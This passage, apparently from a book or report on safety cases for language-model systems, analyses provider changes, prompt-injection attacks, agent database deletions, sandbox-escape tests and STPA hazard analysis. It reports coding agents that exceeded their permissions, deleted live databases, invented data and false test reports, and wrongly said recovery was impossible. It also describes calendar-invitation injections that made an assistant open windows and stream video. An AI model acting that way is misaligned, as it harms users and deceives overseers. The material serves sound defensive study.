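Services can also change by accident. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer responses too often. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice that one fault affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests for almost a month. Users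 could not have detected the fault from the model's name. Anthropic also runs Claude on three hardware platforms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), whereas CASS expects test results to identify the exact hardware.

Anthropic introduced a deliberate kind of variation on 9 June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to the model. If they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions and that it informs users each time.

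A further restriction was invisible at first. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing frontier AI. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, it apologised and made the restriction visible. The 0.03% average is a poor guide to any one product, because the gas company might never trigger such a restriction, while an AI laboratory might do so often.

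Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government imposed export controls on it, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around the safeguards. When access returned on 1 July, a new classifier blocked their technique but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, so Opus 4.8 answered more of the programming questions that customers sent to Fable 5.

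An integrator can test such a service as a whole, including the switch between models, as long as the rule for switching stays the same. Suppose Opus 4.8 answers 5% of the 30,000 test requests. Only 1,500 requests then test that model, enough to show a failure probability below 1 in 500 on the kinds of requests it receives. If a new classifier sends it other kinds of requests, even that limit may not apply.

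### Dated versions, advance notice and frozen weights

Some providers offer dated versions of a model, often called snapshots. An integrator that requests a snapshot by its full name, which is called version pinning, keeps the same parameters until the provider retires that snapshot. This restores part of premise 4 and keeps test results useful for longer. But pinning doesn't necessarily hold constant the servers, classifiers and routing around the model, so it might not have protected integrators from Anthropic's faults in 2025.

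Pinning a model version helps only until the provider retires it. According to AI as Normal Technology, in 2023 OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months and required developers to update regularly. If a version lasted six months, the gas company's single checker would spend almost half that time testing it. Keeping versions available for longer would help, but a car that uses the model may stay on the road for 15 years.

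A pinned version also keeps its known faults. ChatGPT's users received the corrected GPT-4o within about a day because OpenAI controlled the version they used. An integrator with a pinned model must choose between running the faulty version and installing a fix it has not finished testing.

Integrators can control more of the configuration by using the API directly instead of a provider's finished product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made its programming tools worse. One reduced the default amount of reasoning, one had a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and one told the model to keep its text short. The bug got past code reviews and several kinds of tests. The instruction to be brief passed weeks of internal testing before a broader evaluation showed a 3% drop. None of the changes affected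 the API, so companies that used it with their own instructions and reasoning setting avoided these problems.

A contract can require the provider to announce changes in advance. European law already requires providers to give integrators some documentation, but the gas company would also need enough time for a full retest and the right to stay on the old version until the retest was finished. Without that right, the company would know only when its evidence would stop applying to the model it was using.

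Such a contract should cover every change to the service, not just those the provider considers significant. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and a provider knows even less about the hazards in someone else's product. The drawback of broad notice is that providers must maintain several versions at once and may deliver repairs more slowly. Sometimes providers have no time to give notice. The export controls on Fable 5 took effect immediately, and customers lost the model for almost three weeks. A safety-related product needs a fallback for such an event, even if its contract guarantees notice.

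Open weights give an integrator the most control. The gas company could download a model, run it on its own computers and decide when anything changes, as the SMIRK team did with its pedestrian detector. No provider could retire that copy. The company would also have to freeze the model's numerical precision, reasoning setting and instructions, as well as the software that runs it. CASS treats even a change in a compiler's optimisation level as a significant modification, because the optimiser may remove a safety check that seems to do nothing. By the same standard, quantising a model would require a new impact analysis and probably new tests.

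The company would then have to do much of the provider's work. It would need hardware, staff to monitor the system and a way to repair weaknesses. Any repair that involved further training would create a version with no test history. Attackers could download the same weights and search for inputs that defeat the model. The company might also have to accept a less capable model, although Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly matched Claude Opus 5.5 at coding.

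A frozen model can still become outdated. New appliances and safety advice would change the messages people send to the gas company and the answers they should receive, so the original 30,000 tests would gradually stop representing the service. The company would eventually have to test again, but it could choose when.

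## Calendar invitations that took over a home assistant

Even if its model is frozen, an assistant that reads emails, web pages and shared files takes in text from people its user may never have met. This makes Premise 5 (an environment that is not hostile) hard to defend, because a stranger can influence the assistant by sending it something to read.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, showed that an attacker could use calendar invitations to take over Gemini, Google's assistant, which can read a user's calendar and operate household devices. They used prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it and the model treats it as an instruction. The attacker needed the victim's email address and an ordinary computer. The researchers attacked only their own accounts.

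### What the assistant did

In the household tests, a user asked Gemini about upcoming events, and Gemini read a calendar that included the attacker's invitation. Later in the same conversation, without being asked, it opened the flat's windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights. In other tests, it deleted a calendar event, read abuse aloud, revealed the user's approximate location, sent meeting titles to an outside server, and started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user.

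Nassi and colleagues count 14 scenarios. They took one, disinformation, from earlier work. In another, they say, an attacker could use their email theft attack to build a worm that spreads by email from one user's assistant to the next.

No device malfunctioned in any of the household tests. The calendar delivered an invitation and the window controller carried out a valid command, so an engineer who checked either one alone would have found nothing wrong. The assistant was also allowed to open windows, since some users want it to.

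The researchers rated the risks by adapting ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. They scored each attack for its effect on money, daily life, safety and privacy, and took the worst score as its impact. Opening a window counts as severe for safety because a burglar could climb in, while controlling the boiler or the lights counts as moderate. The top safety score is for threats to life, such as taking over a moving car.

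| Outcome | Risk as found | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Windows opened, user filmed, emails stolen, worm | Critical | Medium |
| Meeting details stolen, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Boiler or lights switched on, user located, abuse read aloud | High | Low |
| Spam, calendar events deleted, file downloaded | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

Ten of the 14 outcomes rate as high or worse, which is 71%, although the paper gives 73%.

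The likelihood score measures how easy an attack is by averaging six factors, each scored from 0 to 3: equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and what the victim has to do. Most of the attacks total 15 points, an average of 2.5. An average of 2.4 or more is rated "very likely".

The last column is the researchers' judgement, since they did not test the defences they proposed. They reasoned that, with those defences in place, an attacker would need advanced expertise, a cluster of processors and several months. That gives 7 points, an average of 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which an attack becomes "moderately likely". If an attacker could prepare in under a month, one extra point would make the attack "moderately likely" and return the window and video attacks to high risk. Khlaaf warns that scoring schemes for security threats tend to be subjective.

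The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to respond and accelerated defences it was already developing. It extended the use of confirmations, so that users have to approve sensitive actions such as controlling a device, and it improved its handling of suspicious links and its classifiers for malicious instructions. It then reran the original attacks, with many variations, and reported that the defences held. In its statement, Google called the scenarios theoretical, although the researchers had filmed the attacks on a working product. For the windows, the confirmation is probably the most valuable change because it can work even when the model tries to follow the attacker's instruction, provided the user reads the request before approving it.

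### Why safety and security grew apart

A safety engineer could analyse the same hazard, a window opening when nobody wants it to, without considering an attacker. The assistant might mishear a command, or a relay might stick. The engineer would estimate how often each happens over the operational profile, add up the frequencies and decide whether the total is tolerable.

The standards reflect this difference in method. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by their probability of failure. At the strictest of its four levels, a function that acts on demand must fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. IEC 62443, the series on industrial control system security, also has four levels, but they are based on the type of attacker. The lowest covers casual or accidental violations, and the highest covers skilled, highly motivated attackers with extensive resources. For cars, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions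 and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks.

For a long time, the two groups could work separately because attackers had trouble reaching safety equipment, which ran on specialised hardware with no outside connection. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) argued that this was no longer true. Manufacturers were building safety systems from standard computers and network equipment, and the supposed gap between those systems and the outside world often didn't exist. The paper's subtitle, "If it's not secure, it's not safe", is the origin of the slogan that Britain's protective security authority later promoted.

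Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed an outline safety case for a device such as an infusion pump, claim by claim. The hazards stayed the same when they considered attacks, but much of the argument needed more support. The claim that a delivered pump matches the one engineers evaluated now had to cover tampering in the supply chain. Someone might have deliberately made the software tools fail to report a fault. A pump that was secure when a hospital bought it could become insecure as attackers improved, so the hospital might have to replace it sooner.

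The attacks also cast doubt on the assumption that safety barriers fail independently. If two barriers each fail once in a thousand demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. But an attacker who knows about both can defeat them one after the other, so multiplying the two failure rates no longer gives the chance that both fail.

Progress in combining safety and security analysis has been slow. SCSC's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) offers a framework for a joint argument and notes that there was still little guidance on how to structure one. For now, engineers usually connect the two analyses at specific points. One example, from University of York guidance on autonomous systems, is an attacker who feeds false data to the software that sets a vehicle's target speed. The vehicle could then hit obstacles that its sensors had correctly detected, or brake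 suddenly in the middle of a junction.

### Instructions and data in one channel

An attacker has to get into the vehicle's network before falsifying that data. A security team can try to prevent this, and as long as it succeeds, the safety engineers are right to assume that the inputs are genuine. The calendar attack needed no break-in, because an invitation from a stranger is a normal input that the assistant is designed to read.

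The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out its view of the problem in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The post compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. In an SQL injection, someone types a command into a web form, such as a box for a name, and a badly written site passes it to the database, which runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

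A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's invitation as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts what comes next. Developers can mark some of the text as data or train the model to give it less weight. These measures make the model less likely to follow an instruction in the data, but they don't rule it out, as a parameterised query does for a database. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have an equally complete fix.

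He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The sender of the invitation had no permission to open the windows, but used Gemini's. Treating the model this way means assuming that an attacker can use every tool the model can use, and asking what the worst result would be. Some designs reduce the damage by keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. If a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains, the NCSC advises that it may be a poor use for a language model.

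This means the safety engineer can no longer rely on anyone to control who can supply inputs to the model. Inputs can come from any user and from the author of any document, web page or email that the model reads.

### A filter that stops 99% of attacks

Suppose a filter stops 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent. The chance that it stops all n attempts is 0.99^n, so the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^n. That is 1% for one attempt, 10% for ten, 63% for a hundred and above 99% for 500.

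A 1% failure rate would matter much less in ordinary service, where dangerous inputs are rare. If one calendar entry in a million contained a dangerous instruction by accident, a filter that stopped 99% of these instructions would let one through in every hundred million entries. But an attacker chooses the input, so its rarity in the normal operational profile offers no protection.

The hidden maintenance mode in Ladkin and Littlewood's example is an extreme case, because someone who knew the right combination of inputs could trigger it every time. Safety engineers usually estimate an average over the inputs a system will receive, whereas security engineers have to consider the worst input an attacker can find.

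To keep an attacker with a hundred independent attempts below a 5% chance of succeeding even once, the filter would have to stop all but about 1 in 2,000 attacks. By the 3/p rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 test attacks with none succeeding. The test attacks would also have to be as good as the ones real attackers will use, and testers cannot know in advance what those will be.

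Assuming that attempts are independent can understate or overstate an attacker's chance of success. Attackers learn from their failures and improve their later attempts. Once they find an attack that works, they can reuse it, and its success rate against the next victim may be close to 100%, whatever the average was during the search. On the other hand, a hundred versions of one bad idea may all fail for the same reason.

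If an assistant locked an account after five suspicious messages, the 1% filter would fail with a probability of only about 5%, but only if attackers had to practise on the victim's account. Nassi and colleagues worked out their attacks on their own Gemini accounts, and anyone else with an account could have done the same. An attacker might make hundreds of attempts this way before sending the victim a single invitation.

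### When the user is the attacker

The user may also be hostile. Nassi and colleagues give the example of a customer who manipulates a company's chatbot into granting a discount. If the system can act on the physical world, the victim may be a neighbour or a passer-by, such as a pedestrian behind a car whose driver orders it to reverse.

A malicious user has several advantages over a stranger who sends an invitation. The user sees every reply and can adjust the next request, while the stranger may never find out what happened. The user also has authority over the system, so the attack can be a plain request for something the system can do. Asking the user to confirm an action protects a householder from a stranger's invitation, but it is useless when the user is the attacker.

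The provider therefore has to train the model to refuse some users or add classifiers that block them. Either measure can also affect honest users. Anthropic tests for malicious use separately from prompt injection. It reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious requests to coding and computer-use agents about as often as its recent models did, and still helped with harmless security work. An integrator needs the results of both kinds of test, because a model that resists prompt injection may still do what a malicious user asks.

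Conventional safety analysis treats the user mostly as someone who makes mistakes, such as a driver who relies too heavily on an assistance system, and analysts can study how often drivers do that. An attacker who rewrites a request until the model accepts it is harder to include, because how often the successful wording occurs depends on the attacker's persistence.

### What the 2026 measurements show

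The security company Gray Swan held a public competition with the UK's AI Security Institute and several developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

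The attackers also had to conceal their success. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary, so the user sees a normal reply and misses the deadline. This matters for any safety argument that relies on the user noticing a problem.

For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so when the competition ended, the attackers were not running out of attacks that worked. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies.

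The competition was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would often have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not study attacks over several turns.

Attack success rates against the same model can vary widely between tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, in which single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded in 4.7% of cases. That is about nine times its rate in the competition, where the average included beginners and failed experiments. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, it would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred.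 Some test cases probably resisted nearly every attack while others failed after a few, so the single-attempt rate alone is not enough to calculate the risk from a persistent attacker.

Results also depend on what the model is doing. The table shows results for later Claude models. The figures come from Anthropic's own reports, as cited by VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The tests used different attacks, so the rows do not form a single trend.

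| Model (2026) | Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% in one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% within 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.8 (May) | Coding | 7.03% in one attempt, 2.09% with safeguards |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 5.5% within 15 attempts |
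| Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 0% in 129 scenarios |

Opus 4.8 appears to be worse than the older Opus 4.6 at resisting attacks on coding. However, VentureBeat explains that the testers used an automated attacker that adapts to the model. The success rate depends on the attacker as well as the model, so the apparent decline may only reflect better attacks.

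Results from outside the companies vary just as widely. In the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), published in October, 19.6% of attack runs compromised the agent, but that average includes several older models. Attacks could also do damage without taking control of the agent. For example, GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of its tasks normally, but only 62.6% when the material it read contained an attack. *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on the leading models of every provider tested, including Gemini 4 Carbon.

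### What a lower success rate can support

An optimist could reply to the NCSC that a risk does not need a complete fix if it becomes small enough. Opus 5's results support this view, and Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 even more robust on the external benchmark. Safety engineers accept residual risks in every other component, so they have no reason to demand a zero failure rate from this one.

They would, however, ask how strong the evidence is. By the 3/p rule, no successes in 129 scenarios gives 95% confidence only that attackers would succeed in fewer than about 2.3% of similar scenarios, provided the attackers are no better than the testers. The Opus 5 figures also apply to Anthropic's own software, so an integrator who builds a different product around the model would have to repeat the measurements on that product.

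More testing does not always add proportionally more evidence. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a large set of successful attacks may be mostly repeats of one attack, much as many of SMIRK's test images were frames of the same scene. Zorz also reports that training on more attacks left some agents easier to hijack. Skilled testers have repeatedly got past defences that had stopped every attack in the developers' own evaluations.

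Lowering the success rate of each independent attempt from 2% to 0.5% raises the average number of attempts an attacker needs from 50 to 200. This deters people with little time or skill and gives the operator more chances to notice an attack. David C recommends recording failed tool calls because they may show that someone is still refining an attack.

A safety case could therefore include a claim, similar to IEC 62443's levels, that an attacker with stated skills, knowledge and number of attempts has less than a stated chance of success against this version of the product. Recurring tests would help keep the claim current. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's competition between late 2025 and August 2026, and describes a new three-week contest in which participants attack agents in their production software. The claim would still need an expiry date, because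 a new attack can invalidate it even if the product stays the same.

The usual safety claim is that harm will occur less than once in a given number of hours. That frequency is the frequency of attacks multiplied by their chance of success, and tests measure only the chance of success. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that the security organisation OWASP still ranks prompt injection as the top risk for language model applications, despite few known incidents. Even if attacks are rare now, they could quickly become more frequent for reasons unrelated to the product. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools to attack AI agents.

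How much this matters depends on what the model can do. A householder might accept a 2% chance that a determined stranger can switch on the lights, because the harm is small and easy to reverse. If the model can also open the windows of a ground-floor flat, the safety case would have to show that a stranger's message cannot open them even when the model follows the instructions in it.

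## A coding agent that deleted a company's database

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a company's live database, although its user had told it to change nothing. No attacker was involved. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. This one belonged to Replit, a service where people describe the software they want in ordinary language and the agent writes and runs it. The user was Jason Lemkin, whose company, SaaStr, runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. The case concerns premise 6 (limited authority over the world).

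### What happened at SaaStr

Lemkin posted about the project almost daily, and much of the record consists of those posts and screenshots. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) covers the posts from 12 July, when Lemkin was delighted to have built a prototype in a few hours. By 18 July, Lemkin was complaining that the agent covered up bugs with invented data and false test reports. Lemkin then announced that the agent had deleted the database, which by SaaStr's count held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

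Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which meant that the agent should change nothing without permission. SaaStr mentions eleven warnings in capital letters. Some of them may not have been about the freeze, since The Register quotes Lemkin's remark about the warnings alongside a different fault, a database of 4,000 fictional people.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had run commands without authorisation and had "panicked" when its database queries returned nothing (Fortune, 2025). This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model generates such an account in the same way as any other text. A log of the commands would be more reliable.

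The agent also wrongly stated that every version of the database was gone, so Replit could not restore it. Lemkin tried the rollback function and it worked, but the false report had nearly made the loss permanent. SaaStr explains that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, but The Stack points out that Replit's public quick-start guide already described rollback as covering database changes. Fortune credits Lemkin with the recovery, while an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit.

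The deletion was possible because Replit used one database for both testing and live service, which Lemkin had not realised. Within days, Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate test and live databases, improve rollback and add a mode that let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it was a real freeze. Lemkin had posted on 20 July that nobody could enforce a freeze on such a service, and seconds later the agent broke the freeze again.

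The separation is the most important of these fixes because it doesn't depend on what the agent does. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads it through a copy. The agent can still affect the live database indirectly. When a user publishes a new version, Replit updates the live database with any structural changes the agent made to the test database, such as removing columns. Replit flags changes that could destroy data and waits for the user's approval. This protects users who understand the warning, but Replit also markets the service to people who cannot program and may not understand it.

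### A second deletion, nine months later

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent deleted the database in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, which hosted the data. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the outage lasted 30 hours.

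Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) describes how the agent met a credential mismatch during its task, searched for another credential, and found an access token in an unrelated file. According to a post-mortem by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF, Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete live data.

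In Railway's post-mortem, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the token had the widest of several levels of access, and that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface deleted data immediately. The request also made the backups appear to be gone, although Railway later recovered everything. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to its programming interface.

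The same premise failed at both companies, but in different ways. Replit had deliberately given its agent access to live data. At PocketOS, nobody had meant to give the agent that access, but it gained it through a file it found. A list of the permissions granted for the task would therefore have omitted this access.

### The reach of a command line

SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking demonstrator, can only brake. Even if its neural network produced nonsense, SMIRK could not make the car change lanes or unlock its doors.

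An agent with a command line can run any program on the computer, write new ones and send requests to other computers, using any credentials it can reach. It can use the same tool to correct a spelling mistake or erase a customer's records, and the two commands may differ by a few characters. The task description doesn't limit what the agent can do, so an engineer has to examine its permissions to work out the worst possible outcome.

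Companies have nevertheless been extending this authority because it makes agents more useful. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine there. Anthropic reports steady progress in making failures less likely. But if failures become ten times rarer while the possible damage grows a hundredfold, the risk still rises tenfold.

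### Why a freeze in words is not an interlock

Engineers install interlocks on machine blades because an interlock works regardless of what the machine's controller is doing.

Lemkin's freeze had no such independence. It was only text for the model to read, so it made a destructive command less likely but not impossible. The database had no record of the freeze and carried out the agent's command as it would have for any authorised user.

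Repeating the instruction does not add independent barriers, because all eleven warnings to one model depend on the same mechanism. Whatever makes the model disregard one warning may make it disregard the rest.

Withdrawing the agent's permission to write to the database would have been closer to an interlock, because any attempt to delete it would then have failed with an error message. A model can also be told about a boundary that does not exist. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models were told they had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected them, and entered other organisations' systems.

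### A thousand steps in a row

Small error rates matter in long tasks. Suppose an agent has a 99.9% chance of getting each step right, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them. The chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 95% would require reducing the error rate from 1 step in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,500.

Real errors are probably not independent, since an agent that has misunderstood its task may make one mistake after another. For the same average error rate, more tasks would then finish without any error, and the rest would contain more errors on average.

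Agents also correct themselves. When a program won't run or a test fails, the agent can repair its work. If it repairs 90% of its errors before they have consequences, uncorrected errors occur on 1 step in 10,000, and the chance of finishing 1,000 steps without one rises to about 90%. If it repairs 99%, the chance is 99%. An agent can therefore finish long programming jobs even though it often makes mistakes.

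This works only for reversible errors. Suppose that one error in a hundred does permanent damage, such as deleting data that has no backup. At the original error rate, the agent would do permanent damage in 1 step in 100,000, or in about 1% of the 1,000-step tasks, however well it repairs its other errors. A company that runs a hundred such tasks a day should expect permanent damage about once a day.

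An agent can also cause harm while trying to fix a problem. The PocketOS agent was trying to get past a credential problem when it deleted the database, and Replit's agent, by its own account, was reacting to empty query results. Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to continue and may make things worse. This is a hosting company's impression, unsupported by measurements, but both deletions are consistent with it.

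Railway's 48-hour window makes deletions reversible, though it doesn't make agents more accurate. Somebody still has to notice the deletion within two days and know that recovery is possible. Lemkin's agent had wrongly said that recovery was impossible.

### How newer models behave at a weak boundary

Newer models stay within set boundaries more often. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 10 November 2026. Anthropic tested it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

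Anthropic described its method two weeks later. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) presents an evaluation that gives a model a routine task in a flawed sandbox and places something that would help with the task outside it. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), adds that the evaluation has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. Some prompts stress urgency, but none permits the model to leave the sandbox. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the flawed one, and the models run without the safeguards of Anthropic's products.

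Siren separates three kinds of behaviour: reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without a reasonable belief that this is allowed. By its description, the 3.1% figure belongs with the second. On the third and most serious measure, the rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. Those newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Counting any contact with the outside as a breach therefore gives a far higher rate than counting only misuse.

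In these tests, models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when the system prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told them to stop and report if they lacked access. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or less, so Lemkin's warnings might have worked better on a 2026 model. An integrator should write such instructions, but they don't replace an interlock, because a model may still ignore them.

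In a test of 1,700 independent scenarios, a measured rate of 3.1% would be accurate to within about one percentage point. The larger uncertainty is how often a deployed agent meets such a situation. Anthropic built the scenarios to be tempting and cautions against reading the results as real-world probabilities. If a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day, and one task in 1,000 offers both a gap in the sandbox and something useful beyond it, the agents would face 10 such situations a day. They would use what they found about four times a day at Mythos 5's rate of 39%, and about once every three days at 3.1%. This large improvement could support a claim that the model makes breaches less frequent, but not that the agent stays inside the sandbox or that a breach would do little harm.

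Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's automated audits, 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5 transcripts showed internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. A critic of the company, cheema (2026), objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how recognising a test changes its models' behaviour.

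If Mythos 5.2 recognised 43% of the sandbox scenarios as tests and never used outside resources in those, its rate in the others would be 5.4%, still far below 39%. For its rate in unrecognised scenarios to be 39%, it would have had to recognise about 92% of all the scenarios. The improvement is therefore probably real, though its size in actual use is uncertain.

Artificial scenarios do not fully explain the older model's poor results. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs of a British government test with internet access, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

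### Hazard analysis when no component has failed

No component broke in either deletion, just as none broke when Gemini opened the windows, so an engineer who asked how each part could fail would not have predicted the deletions. With Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers instead look for commands that could be unsafe even if every part works as designed. They already use it in aviation, rail and the car industry, and Khlaaf has proposed it for AI.

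STPA has four stages. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a control structure, a diagram that shows which controllers can give commands, what they control, and what information they get back. The controllers can be people, teams, programs or AI agents. Next, the analysts examine how each command could be unsafe. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe command.

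*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an imagined AI company where an agent of unknown trustworthiness helps with research and might steal confidential code. The table shows how STPA's four questions apply to one command from Mylius's example and how they might apply to Replit's agent.

| How a command can be unsafe | Shutting down the research agent (Mylius) | Changing a live database (Replit) |
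|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when needed | The team leaves the agent running while it steals code | The agent leaves customers' records wrong |
| Giving it causes a hazard | The team stops the agent when nothing has happened | The agent deletes records during a freeze |
| Wrong time or order | The team delays the shutdown | The agent alters a table before anyone backs it up |
| Wrong duration | The team keeps the agent off for too long | The agent keeps its access after the task ends |

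Mylius then traced four unsafe commands to possible causes. Managers might delay a shutdown because they want the research finished. A bug might leave the agent's memory intact after a reset, with no check to catch it. The agent might persuade a human auditor that malicious code is harmless. It might also pass information to itself across memory resets by making small changes to files it is allowed to edit. Only the bug is a component failure in the ordinary sense.

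An earlier sketch of a safety case for the same scenario had left such causes implicit. The comparison slightly favours STPA because that sketch was never meant to be exhaustive. Mylius also accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. The analysis was done on paper and followed only one of 18 hazards in detail, so Mylius recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers. The best practical evidence for STPA comes from a different field, the reliability of online services. Two Google engineers who worked part-time on one service for five months found defects that, if fixed, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

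STPA needs a list of commands, and nobody can list everything an agent might type at a command line. Analysts can partly avoid this problem by grouping commands by their effect. "The agent changes live data" covers every way of doing so and leads directly to a requirement that the agent have no write access. Mylius's example of the hidden messages in files shows that analysts can also use STPA to find an unplanned use of a permission already in the diagram.

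The method has more difficulty with permissions that are missing from the diagram. An analyst at PocketOS would have drawn a coding agent, a code repository and perhaps a test server, but no line from the agent to the function that deletes live data, because Crane believed that the token could only manage domains. STPA's four questions apply only to lines in the diagram, so they would not have covered this missing connection. An analyst could have found it by listing every credential on the machine and what each one allowed. PocketOS would then have had to keep that list accurate as its staff created new tokens. Giving the agent a separate account with a few narrow permissions would make the list short enough to check.

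## Restricting a general model to one medical use

PocketOS could have protected its database by giving its coding agent fewer permissions. A company can also restrict a general-purpose model to one stated use, an approach called deployment scoping. Medicine is a good test of this approach because medical regulators already authorise products for specific uses.

Suppose a hospital wants a tool for looking up drug interactions. If a pharmacist asks whether a patient can take the antibiotic clarithromycin with the cholesterol drug simvastatin, the tool should warn that the combination can cause serious muscle damage. The model inside the tool could also do things the hospital doesn't want and hasn't tested, such as recommending a dose of morphine or drafting a legal letter.

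### One risk assessment for each use

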